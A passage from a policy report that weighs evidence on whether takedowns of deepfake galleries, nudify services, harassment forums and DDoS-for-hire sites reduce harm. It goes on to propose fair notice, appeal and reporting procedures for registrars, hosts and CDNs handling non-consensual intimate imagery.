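Better AI tools could also explain some of the increase. They make it easier to produce deepfakes but have little effect on the ordinary pornography in the comparison sections. The placebo tests can't rule this out, because they show only that the deepfake sections behaved unusually, not why. On site B, the only significant rise was in "AI-generated" images, which may include pictures of people who do not exist. There was no clear change in the number of images labelled "Fakes", which are altered to look like somebody else, though uploaders may have started to avoid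 that label.

Most importantly, the study does not subtract what disappeared with MrDeepFakes. Han and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many new videos the site had received each week since it opened:

43,000 videos ÷ 300 weeks ≈ 143 videos a week

The rate was probably higher by 2025, and the forum had about as many posts as the site had videos. Even so, site A's 737 extra posts a week could easily outnumber the uploads MrDeepFakes lost. But a post on site A may contain a single picture, while the median video on MrDeepFakes had 14,300 views. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure views, so the total audience could have fallen while posts rose.

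The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that the closure and the law did not deter people from sharing sexual deepfakes. Deterrence should have reduced activity on these three sites, but activity did not fall significantly in any category. For the law, this tests only the effect of its announcement and criminal penalties, because the duty to remove images within 48 hours began in May 2026, eight months after the data end.

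### Half of Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms on 3 September 2022, and several other companies followed. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, then stayed up with few interruptions. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) measured the disruption to the forum directly, using all 10.1 million of its public posts, messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

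By the end of the year, the site's posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. About 87 percent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The core members made up 9 percent of all users and had written 80 percent of the posts. Those who stayed posted almost as often as before.

The users who left do not seem to have gone to a competitor. Many moved to the forum's own Telegram channels during the outages and returned when it reopened, while activity at its main rival did not change significantly. The publicity also attracted new people. Web searches for the forum briefly rose sevenfold, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined. Their posts were more abusive than those of existing members for the first few weeks.

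Vu and colleagues compared the months before and after Cloudflare's decision without building a synthetic control. The lack of one matters less here than it would for MrDeepFakes, because the forum's activity dropped to zero when it went offline and there is little doubt about the cause. The larger problem is that the forum at times regained its earlier level of activity after the main study period. In mid-2023 it moved mostly to the dark web, which needs special software to visit.

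The researchers attribute the forum's survival partly to its owner, who had not been arrested and had the skill and determination to keep rebuilding it. They doubt that action against individual providers can be very effective while the people who maintain a site remain free to continue. They had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were any safer.

### Attack services that came back

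Services that sell attacks on other websites are businesses, like nudify services. About half of the 48 whose domain names the police seized in December 2022 came back, with far less traffic. Vu and colleagues also measured the total amount of harm, which neither the MrDeepFakes nor the Kiwi Farms researchers could do. They used three databases of attacks and the numbers that the services advertised, and adjusted for long-term and seasonal trends.

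Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent after the seizures but recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of this drop, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four data sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable police action.

In May 2023 the police seized another 13 domain names belonging to 11 services, nine of which they had already targeted the previous December. All 11 services returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. But hardly anyone visited their new domains, and that traffic gradually fell to almost nothing.

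A seizure could ruin a particular seller without doing lasting damage to the trade because customers had alternatives. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized domain names tried more than one of them, so they already knew of other services. Two large services that together reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves, and new small ones opened.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one of the 15 attack services the FBI seized in December 2018 was back among the world's million most visited sites within three days of the seizure. Customers could log in with their old passwords, so the operator had evidently kept the accounts.

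### Names lost again and again

Repeated action seems to do more lasting damage. In a study for the Anti-Defamation League, Squire tracked four extremist sites or groups through two public rankings of the most popular domain names. The neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer changed its domain name at least 16 times after 2017 because registrars kept cancelling it. In one ranking, the site fell to a quarter or less of its former level within months, while in the other, some early replacement names were almost as popular as the original. By 2020, the site had lost most of its popularity in both rankings.

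A forum for supporters of Donald Trump did much better. Reddit restricted it for months before banning it in 2020, which gave its users time to settle on a separate website. That site changed its name in early 2021, and its ranking recovered within six months. Squire also describes Nicholas Fuentes, a white nationalist who lost access to large video platforms and had to pay for his own streaming service. His audience shrank from tens of thousands of viewers a night to thousands.

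Rankings are a rough measure because they compare a site with others instead of counting its visitors. Search engines may also have demoted these sites at the same time. Squire chose four cases in which the owners decided to continue, which leaves out sites that closed for good, so the study may understate what takedowns can achieve.

### The closest match for a nudify service

A nudify service resembles an attack service much more than Kiwi Farms or the Daily Stormer. Kiwi Farms had members who knew one another and would wait for the forum to return, and the Daily Stormer had readers who wanted one particular author. A nudify customer wants a picture and will use any site that delivers it. Both nudify and attack services sell subscriptions or credits to people with little technical skill, and in both trades some sites are storefronts for a program that somebody else runs.

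Customers also have to find the service and trust it with their money. ISD found that most visits to the largest nudify sites are direct or come from search engines, and a hold on the domain name interrupts both. If the operator returns under a similar name, search engines and registries can recognise the site more easily. Vu and colleagues report that attack services almost vanished from search results after British police sent Google removal requests in 2024. Similar requests could make a hold on a nudify site more effective.

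Payment is another weak point. Customers of seized attack services complained about losing days they had paid for, and some operators offered extra days to keep those customers. A nudify site that sells prepaid coins would face the same complaints. When PayPal closed attack services' accounts in 2017, the services' revenue fell significantly, though many then switched to cryptocurrency.

The MrDeepFakes case is better evidence about galleries than about nudify services. A gallery that loses its files may have nothing to reopen with, while a nudify operator needs only the program and a new server, or access to another company's API. Nudify services will therefore probably return faster than galleries.

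The results of the attack-service takedowns may overstate what a provider could achieve alone. In December 2022 the police also arrested seven people, and British police set up fake attack services to make customers distrust the real ones. A registrar that drops one nudify site can do neither. The site would probably lose much of its traffic, but most of its customers could go to one of the other 180 that ISD counted. To reduce total use, providers would have to act together against the largest services, and keep acting as those services moved to new domain names.

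### Visits to nudify sites since 2025

The available traffic figures show no sign that the trade has shrunk. Indicator found that visits to ten leading nudify sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, to just over 10 million a month. MrDeepFakes closed and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law around the start of that period. Neither event seems to have deterred the people who make fake nudes, although visits might have grown faster without the closure and the law.

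Visits shifted considerably between sites while the total stayed stable, so customers evidently change services even when nobody has taken one down. The main address of one well-known service received 1.98 million visits in October, about a million more than its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The ten sites together gained only about 400,000. If the service is among the ten, the other nine must have lost about 600,000 visits between them, though this estimate is rough because the two comparisons start from different periods.

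Advertising helps operators replace the customers they lose, because a service that has lost its name can buy visitors for the new one as long as platforms accept its ads. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. In the two weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, it found ten nudify services still using Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram or X to reach customers.

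Figures for 2026 come from different lists of sites, so they are not directly comparable with Indicator's. But the ten most popular nudify sites received over six million visits from the EU in October 2026, more than half of what Indicator's ten had received worldwide a year earlier, so the trade is probably not in steep decline. None of these figures compares visits to the same nudify site before and after a provider dropped it, although that would be the most useful evidence for a registrar or host.

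### Four meanings of success

Takedown announcements usually report that a site is offline. That does not show that its operator has stopped offering such services, that fewer people use them, or that the victims' images are gone.

| Takedown | Site offline | Operator stopped | Total use reduced | Victims' images gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Yes | Apparently | Unknown; no significant fall on three other sites | Unknown |
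| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | For about two weeks in total | No | Forum activity halved, then at times recovered | No; the old posts came back |
| Attack services, December 2022 | 23 of 48 did not return | Some did | Attacks down 20–40% for up to six weeks | Not applicable |
| Attack services, May 2023 | All 11 returned | No | No clear change | Not applicable |
| Manhattan deepfake sites, 2026 | At first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

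It is hard to confirm that an operator has stopped. Of the 23 attack services that never came back, only two openly gave up, and some of the others may have reopened under unrelated names. Journalists publicly linked a Canadian pharmacist to MrDeepFakes the same year the site closed, so losing a provider may not have been the only reason it stayed closed.

None of these studies measured the outcome in the last column, which matters most to a woman in one of the images. When MrDeepFakes closed, its 43,000 videos lost their best-known public address, which made them harder for strangers to find. But uploaders presumably kept their own files, and any visitor could have saved a copy. Posts on site A often link to separate file-sharing services, where the files would remain if site A closed.

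Closing a nudify service does little for existing victims. Greig reports that the Manhattan district attorney knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes. A partner can still carry out that threat after the website is gone. SWGfL wants the law to require platforms that host photos and videos to use its StopNCII.org fingerprints, which could keep the picture off those platforms if the victim has a copy to fingerprint.

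## What a fair procedure would contain

A hold on a nudify site may spare some women from new fakes, but a provider could also take a lawful business offline by mistake. Safeguards against such mistakes usually take time, and much of the harm from the delay falls on the woman in the picture. Qiwei and colleagues note that people can copy an intimate image to several platforms at once, so a removal a week late may leave her with many more copies to pursue. Providers should therefore use the slow safeguards only where a mistake would do the most damage.

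Providers can borrow from several published models. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network has a guide for registries and registrars. The Manila Principles, written by civil society groups from around the world, cover all companies that carry other people's content. Public Interest Registry's *Anti-Abuse Policy* applies to .org and lets the owners of suspended names appeal to an outside party. ICANN has two procedures in which outside experts decide trademark disputes over domain names.

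### Standing and evidence

Standing is the right to bring a complaint. Limiting it makes the procedure harder to misuse against a competitor, a critic or a former partner. The Manila Principles require anyone who claims that content is unlawful to show standing and declare that the information is accurate. For a gallery, the natural complainant is a woman shown in it or somebody she has authorised. But victims of a nudify service rarely know which site made the picture, so the same limit would do harm there. Anyone who has recorded the site's advertising should be able to report it.

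A signed declaration takes a few minutes, but an identity check could take days and would leave the victim's name in another company's files. A provider could skip the check when the site describes its pictures as fakes of real people.

Penalties for false complaints do not delay honest victims. ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System* (2026), or URS, the faster of the two trademark procedures, bars complainants for a year if they file two abusive complaints or lie once about something important. A second such lie gets them banned permanently. (The 2026 text is a draft, but its changes mainly concern intergovernmental organisations.) Losing a case does not by itself count as abuse. A procedure for NCII victims would need the same rule, or some of them would be afraid to complain.

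Evidence requirements prevent holds based on a rumour or a keyword. The Manila Principles call for the legal basis of the complaint, the location of the material and some consideration of the defences available to whoever posted it. A student reporting a fake nude probably can't supply all that without a lawyer. The provider could instead use a form to ask her for the page's address, whether the picture shows her and whether she agreed to it. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network recommends screenshots, which suit a price list or a fake bank page. But a screenshot of the picture would create another copy of it, so the provider should accept the address and a description instead.

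Much of the delay comes from incomplete complaints. The URS gives complainants no chance to correct a faulty one. The slower procedure, the UDRP, is the better model for victims here, because ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) allow five days for corrections. Registrars must already confirm receipt of an abuse report, according to ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*. The confirmation must identify the registrar, the domain name and the date, so the woman can prove that she complained if she later has to go to the registry.

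### The order of approach

Complaints about content should normally go to the site's operator and host before its registrar and registry, which can only suspend the whole domain and could take down 10,000 pages because of three. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network leaves CDNs out of its sequence for these complaints. Complainants should contact the CDN first to find out who the host is, and again if the host refuses to act, because the CDN can block a single page.

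Following this order can be slow. The Network gives 48 hours as an example of how long a registrant might get to fix a problem. If the operator, the host, the CDN and the registrar each took 48 hours in turn, the registry would not hear about the complaint for more than a week:

4 × 2 days = 8 days

The woman can avoid most of this delay by writing to all of them on the same day. The registrar and registry would then prepare their decisions but wait for the host's deadline to pass. They should not wait for anyone who clearly won't act, such as the operator of a site that exists only to undress people, or a host that advertises that it ignores complaints.

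Each company a complainant writes to learns her name. The Network recommends that a notice to the registrant normally contain only what he needs to investigate and fix the problem. For NCII, this should rule out forwarding her full complaint to him.

### Notice to the registrant

A warning before the provider acts gives the owner a chance to delete the page or point out a mistake. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network recommends warning owners first about content complaints, and telling them afterwards when there is technical abuse or a court order. The Manila Principles give both the owner and the provider a right to be heard before any restriction, except in exceptional circumstances, when a review must follow as soon as practicable.

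The trademark procedures lock the domain name so that the owner can't evade the case by transferring it. Under the UDRP, the registrar has two business days to lock the name and must not tell the owner about the complaint until it has done so. ICANN's rules then require notice by post and email to every contact on record, to any email address on the site and to the standard "postmaster" address at the domain. Sending the notice so widely costs almost nothing, and the owner might otherwise miss it because the registration details may be out of date.

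The risk of giving advance notice depends heavily on who receives it. The owner of a photo-sharing site will probably delete the unlawful page. A nudify tool, however, keeps running during the 48 hours, and its operator can use that time to send customers to a new address. Locking the domain doesn't prevent this, because a lock freezes the registration but not the site's content.

### Proportionality and reasons

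Under the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's conditions for a hold over content, a registrar should ask how much of the site is abusive, whether the registrant acted in bad faith, whether anything milder would work, and whether enough countries treat the material as illegal. A hold takes effect everywhere, so without the last condition the strictest country could decide what people everywhere may read. The Manila Principles would limit any restriction to the region where the content is unlawful, if the service allows it. A CDN may be able to block a page in only one country, but a registrar cannot limit a hold in that way.

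CSAM easily meets this condition. Galleries of AI-generated NCII nearly meet it, but nudify tools are harder to judge because fewer laws forbid them. The Network doesn't say how many countries are enough, so each registrar would have to set its own standard.

A registrar or registry can avoid most of the delay by deciding in advance which kinds of site qualify. Public Interest Registry normally requires a court order before it suspends a domain name over content, but it makes exceptions where it considers the harm great enough. One exception covers CSAM and "other sites dedicated to non-consensual sexual imagery". This goes further than the 2019 Framework, which the registry helped write and which does not mention sexual images of adults. A gallery of fake nudes under .org clearly falls within the exception. A nudify service might too, although it creates images only when a user requests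 them. Another exception, for sites dedicated to "patently illegal" activity, could cover nudify services in places that ban them.

The provider should give the owner reasons that identify the rule, the pages concerned, the evidence (without the victim's name), how long the measure will last and how to appeal, so that the owner can challenge the actual grounds of the decision. This need not delay the hold, since the provider can send the reasons when it sets it. The public needs an explanation as well. Visitors to a domain name on hold get only an error, but a name suspended under the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) leads to a page about the procedure. A registry could use the same method to explain why a site is missing.

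### Deadlines, appeals and restoration

Without a deadline, a provider can leave a victim's complaint or an owner's appeal unanswered for months. Cases vary too much for a single fixed limit, as ICANN points out for DNS abuse. But a provider can set a default deadline and extend it for a stated reason. It should tell both sides about any extension, unlike the court in the Dajaz1 case, which secretly extended the government's deadline.

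An appeal protects an owner whose site the provider has misjudged. Public Interest Registry's *Anti-Abuse Policy Appeals Process* treats it as one part of due process, along with notice through the registrar, a chance to be heard and a chance to correct the problem. The registry first reviews its own decision free of charge. Its *A Responsible Domain Industry Needs a Responsible Registrant Appeals Process* reports that this review has reversed several suspensions, some of them because a hacker had misused the name. An owner who still disagrees can go to Forum, a private company that charges $1,200 per case and also hears trademark disputes. Since a domain name may cost $10, the free review probably matters more to most small owners.

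The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network requires the owner to provide evidence that is "overwhelming and objective" and that anyone can verify. It argues that registrars aren't courts and should not have to interpret the law. This standard is fair when the owner could respond before the hold. It is much too strict when the provider acted first, because nobody has tested the complaint yet. After an urgent hold, the provider should have to show that its evidence is sound.

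The Network also wants an expert notifier to review the owner's evidence and be willing to withdraw its recommendation. That could correct simple mistakes within a day, but a notifier may be slow to admit its own errors, so the owner still needs someone else to appeal to.

Appeals do victims little harm if the site stays down in the meantime. Under the URS, an owner who missed the deadline to respond can do so up to six months later, and the domain name then works again while an examiner reviews the case from the beginning. This helps an owner who was ill or never received the notice, but it would also put a nudify service back online as soon as its operator filed a response. The hold should therefore continue during an appeal, which is acceptable only if the first review takes days rather than months.

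A provider should be able to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. A host should suspend the account and block public access to its files, but not delete them until the time for an appeal has passed. CSAM is an exception because the law may restrict what a company can keep. A registrar that removes a hold should also tell the notifier and any other company that acted on the same report, or the site may remain unreachable for some visitors. Holds that nobody appeals need a review date, since the Manila Principles call for periodic checks that a restriction is still valid.

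### Public reporting

Published figures reveal errors that no single owner or victim can see. Public Interest Registry's *ORG Anti-Abuse Metrics* is one of the better examples. So far in 2026, the registry has counted 4,621 reports of technical abuse about 3,974 domain names, and 2,632 suspensions. Suspensions amounted to 63 percent of phishing reports but only 32 percent of malware reports. The registry explains that many reported names belong to owners of hacked sites, and that suspension is the wrong remedy for them. This may account for much of the difference.

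The tables also show who set each hold and how many names the registry acted on after a court order. They have no row for NCII involving adults, although the policy covers it, and they don't count appeals or reversals. Adding those figures would not delay any victim's complaint. The tables should also count rejected complaints, because otherwise a registry that did nothing could look careful.

### Courts, expert notifiers and providers as judges

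The groups behind the Manila Principles are the strongest supporters of leaving decisions to courts. They argue that no company should have to restrict content until an independent judge has found it unlawful. Manila Principles' *General questions about intermediary liability* applies this to companies that provide domain names, which it says should not block a name without a judge's order. A host may still enforce its own terms if they are clear and its customers can appeal. In emergencies that the law narrowly defines, a judge may issue an order before hearing the other side, but a hearing must follow.

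A judge is trained to interpret the law and, unlike a registrar, has no financial stake in keeping or dropping a customer. But most victims can't get a court order quickly. Qiwei and colleagues describe civil remedies as often unaffordable, and cite a survey in which fewer than 30 percent of adults who reported NCII to the police found doing so helpful. Court orders are also rare compared with the volume of abuse. Public Interest Registry's 2026 figures include 76 domain names affected by orders from courts and other authorities, compared with the 2,632 suspensions for technical abuse. A hearing before a judge can also be unfair if only the government takes part, as the early American seizures showed.

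An expert notifier is faster than a registrar and knows the material better. The IWF reported 40 cases of CSAM to Public Interest Registry in the same period, and 33 led to a suspension. Registrars carried out 31 of those suspensions, so the registry rarely had to step in. The American Red Cross reported 13 sites that used its likeness to target donors, and all 13 lost their domain names. That result could mean that the Red Cross is always right or that the registry doesn't check its reports carefully. Unlike the IWF, the Red Cross is also the injured party in the cases it reports.

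Providers can act fastest when they decide for themselves, and they have information that outsiders lack, such as the age of an account and the customer's other names. But one company then investigates the complaint, rules on it and hears the appeal. Qiwei and colleagues found that victims suffer from this concentration of power as much as owners might. Some of the people they interviewed were disbelieved, ignored or even punished after reporting, and many stopped using the platform altogether. An abuse desk under pressure to save money can drop a small customer or ignore a victim to avoid an argument.

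Trademark owners have a fourth option, because ICANN's rules let them take a dispute to an outside panel. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is the largest organiser of such panels. It received a record 6,282 cases in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026), and WIPO counts more than 80,000 over 25 years. The 181 sites on ISD's list would add less than 3 percent to the 2025 caseload.

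| | UDRP | URS |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the name | Within 2 business days of a request | Within 24 hours, after up to 2 business days of checks |
| Time for the owner to answer | 20 days, or 24 on request | 14 days, or up to 21 on request |
| Time for the decision | Up to 5 days to appoint a panel, then 14 | Normally 3 business days, at most 5 days |
| Who decides | One or three independent panellists | One trained examiner |
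| Result if the complaint succeeds | Transfer or cancellation | Suspension until the registration ends |
| Approximate total | Almost seven weeks | A little over three weeks |

Both procedures require a published decision. The URS is only for clear cases, so the complainant must prove every element by clear and convincing evidence, and the examiner rejects the complaint if there is a real dispute about the facts. If the domain owner doesn't respond, the examiner must still review the merits.

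Complainants usually win domain-name disputes. At WIPO, 5 percent of the 2025 cases ended in a denial and 15 percent in a settlement, and in the rest the registrant lost the name. Perhaps trademark owners bring only strong cases, but they also pay the fees and choose the organisation that hears the dispute. ICANN wants examiners rotated under the URS so that complainants can't choose a sympathetic one. A procedure for NCII would need the same rule and another source of funding, since victims should not have to pay.

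Three weeks is far too long for a first response to a live nudify site, because in both procedures the domain name keeps working until the decision. But outside examiners could hear appeals against holds that a provider has already placed. The best arrangement is probably for an expert notifier to establish what the site does, the provider to choose the narrowest measure, and an outside examiner to hear any appeal from the owner. Courts would remain open to both sides and would decide cases where the law is unclear.

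### An invented example of errors and delay

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a registrar receives 1,000 reports about abuse sites, of which 900 are sound and 100 are not. Its reviewers accept 95 percent of the sound reports and 20 percent of the unsound ones:

900 × 0.95 = 855 correct holds

100 × 0.20 = 20 wrong holds

20 ÷ (855 + 20) = 2.3 percent of all holds

The damage depends on how long the 20 lawful names stay down. If every owner appeals and gets the name back, together they lose 40 domain-days when appeals take two days and 1,200 when appeals take 60.

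The registrar could instead require more evidence. Suppose its reviewers then accept only 5 percent of the unsound reports, but also only 80 percent of the sound ones, because some victims cannot supply that evidence.

| | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct holds | 855 | 720 |
| Wrong holds | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong holds as a share of all holds | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Abuse sites left online | 45 | 180 |
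| Lawful domain-days lost, 2-day appeals | 40 | 10 |
| Lawful domain-days lost, 60-day appeals | 1,200 | 300 |

The stricter test spares 15 lawful sites but leaves another 135 abuse sites online, nine for every lawful site spared. If each of those abuse sites stays up for another 30 days, until somebody sends a better complaint, that adds 4,050 days of abuse. If a registrar with 60-day appeals switches to the stricter test, the total time lawful sites spend offline falls from 1,200 days to 300. If it keeps the original test and decides appeals in two days, the total falls to 40 days and it misses no additional abuse. On these figures, funding a quick appeals desk does more good than raising the standard of proof.

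Some domain-days matter more than others, but the example counts them all equally. For a name that many people share, such as mooo.com, the benefits of a stricter test would outweigh its drawbacks.

The calculation also assumes that all 20 owners appeal. If ten never do, perhaps because the notice went to an old email address, and their names stay down for a year, they lose 3,650 domain-days however fast the registrar handles appeals. This risk is the best argument for sending notices to every known address and checking old holds without waiting for a complaint. After only ten reversals, the registrar might also think it had made ten mistakes instead of 20. To find mistakes that nobody appealed, it could ask an outsider to recheck a random sample of its decisions, including the complaints it rejected.

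The quality of the reports matters even more. In the survey of publishing sites by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, only 22 percent of the addresses from keyword searches and alerts led to sites with AI-generated NCII. If the registrar received 1,000 reports of that quality, the same reviewers would set 209 correct holds and 156 wrong ones:

156 ÷ (209 + 156) = 43 percent

The reviewers are no less accurate than before, but more than two in five of their holds now take down a lawful site. Expert notifiers are valuable mainly because they filter out most unsound reports before a registrar sees them.

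### When a provider may act before giving notice

Whether a provider can reasonably act before hearing from the site's owner depends on the measure as well as the site. If a host wrongly removes one picture, the owner loses one page for a couple of days, but a victim who waits that long may never get every copy removed. A host can hide a reported intimate image as soon as the complaint looks credible, and hear from the owner afterwards. A hold on a whole domain name needs much stronger grounds. The evidence should be plain from the site itself, the hold should disrupt almost no lawful use, and a warning should be likely to make things worse. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network asks people who report technical abuse as an emergency to explain how the action would help, and to say how long they want it kept secret and why. The same questions would suit an urgent report about a nudify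 site.

In the case of fakery.example, which has 40 pages supporting an undressing tool and uses a bulletproof host, a notifier sends the registrar dated copies of the advertisements and the price list. The registrar opens the site, confirms that the pages match and finds nothing else under the domain name. Within a day, it places a hold and a lock on the name, and it sends the operator its reasons within the same hour. If the operator appeals, someone who did not make the first decision reviews it within two business days. The operator could win by showing that the registrar confused the site with another, or that the tool verifies that the person in the photo has consented.

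The second site, retouch.example, is an invented image editor. Most customers use it to remove backgrounds or repair old photos, but one of its filters undresses people. The host has good reason to write to the owner first, because a hold would cut off every customer and he has a business to protect. The host sends him the evidence and gives him 48 hours to disable the filter. If the site has a public gallery that includes a fake of the complainant, the host hides that picture immediately, whether or not the owner disables the filter. After the deadline, the notifier can check the repair with a photo of an adult who has agreed to the test. If the owner has only renamed the filter, the host can suspend the service. The registrar should get involved only if the host does nothing and the site's main use turns out to be undressing people.

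The third site, Bakery.example, belongs to a bakery. A criminal has hacked the site and hidden a gallery of fake nudes in a folder the owner has never seen. The case closely resembles that of the car-dealer franchise in ICANN's advice to registrars, where the registrar spent up to three business days checking the report and notifying the company. The bakery's host can do better by closing the folder at once and phoning the owner afterwards. The victim gets the images offline within hours, and the bakery can still take orders. If the host doesn't respond, the CDN can block the folder.

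A registrar that sees only the gallery's address might put the bakery's name on hold by mistake. Checking the registration's age and the site's front page should usually prevent this. If it doesn't, the bakery needs the free review more than either of the other owners, because it has done nothing wrong and may have lost its email along with its website. The registrar should therefore accept appeals by telephone, or at least from an email address that doesn't end in bakery.example.
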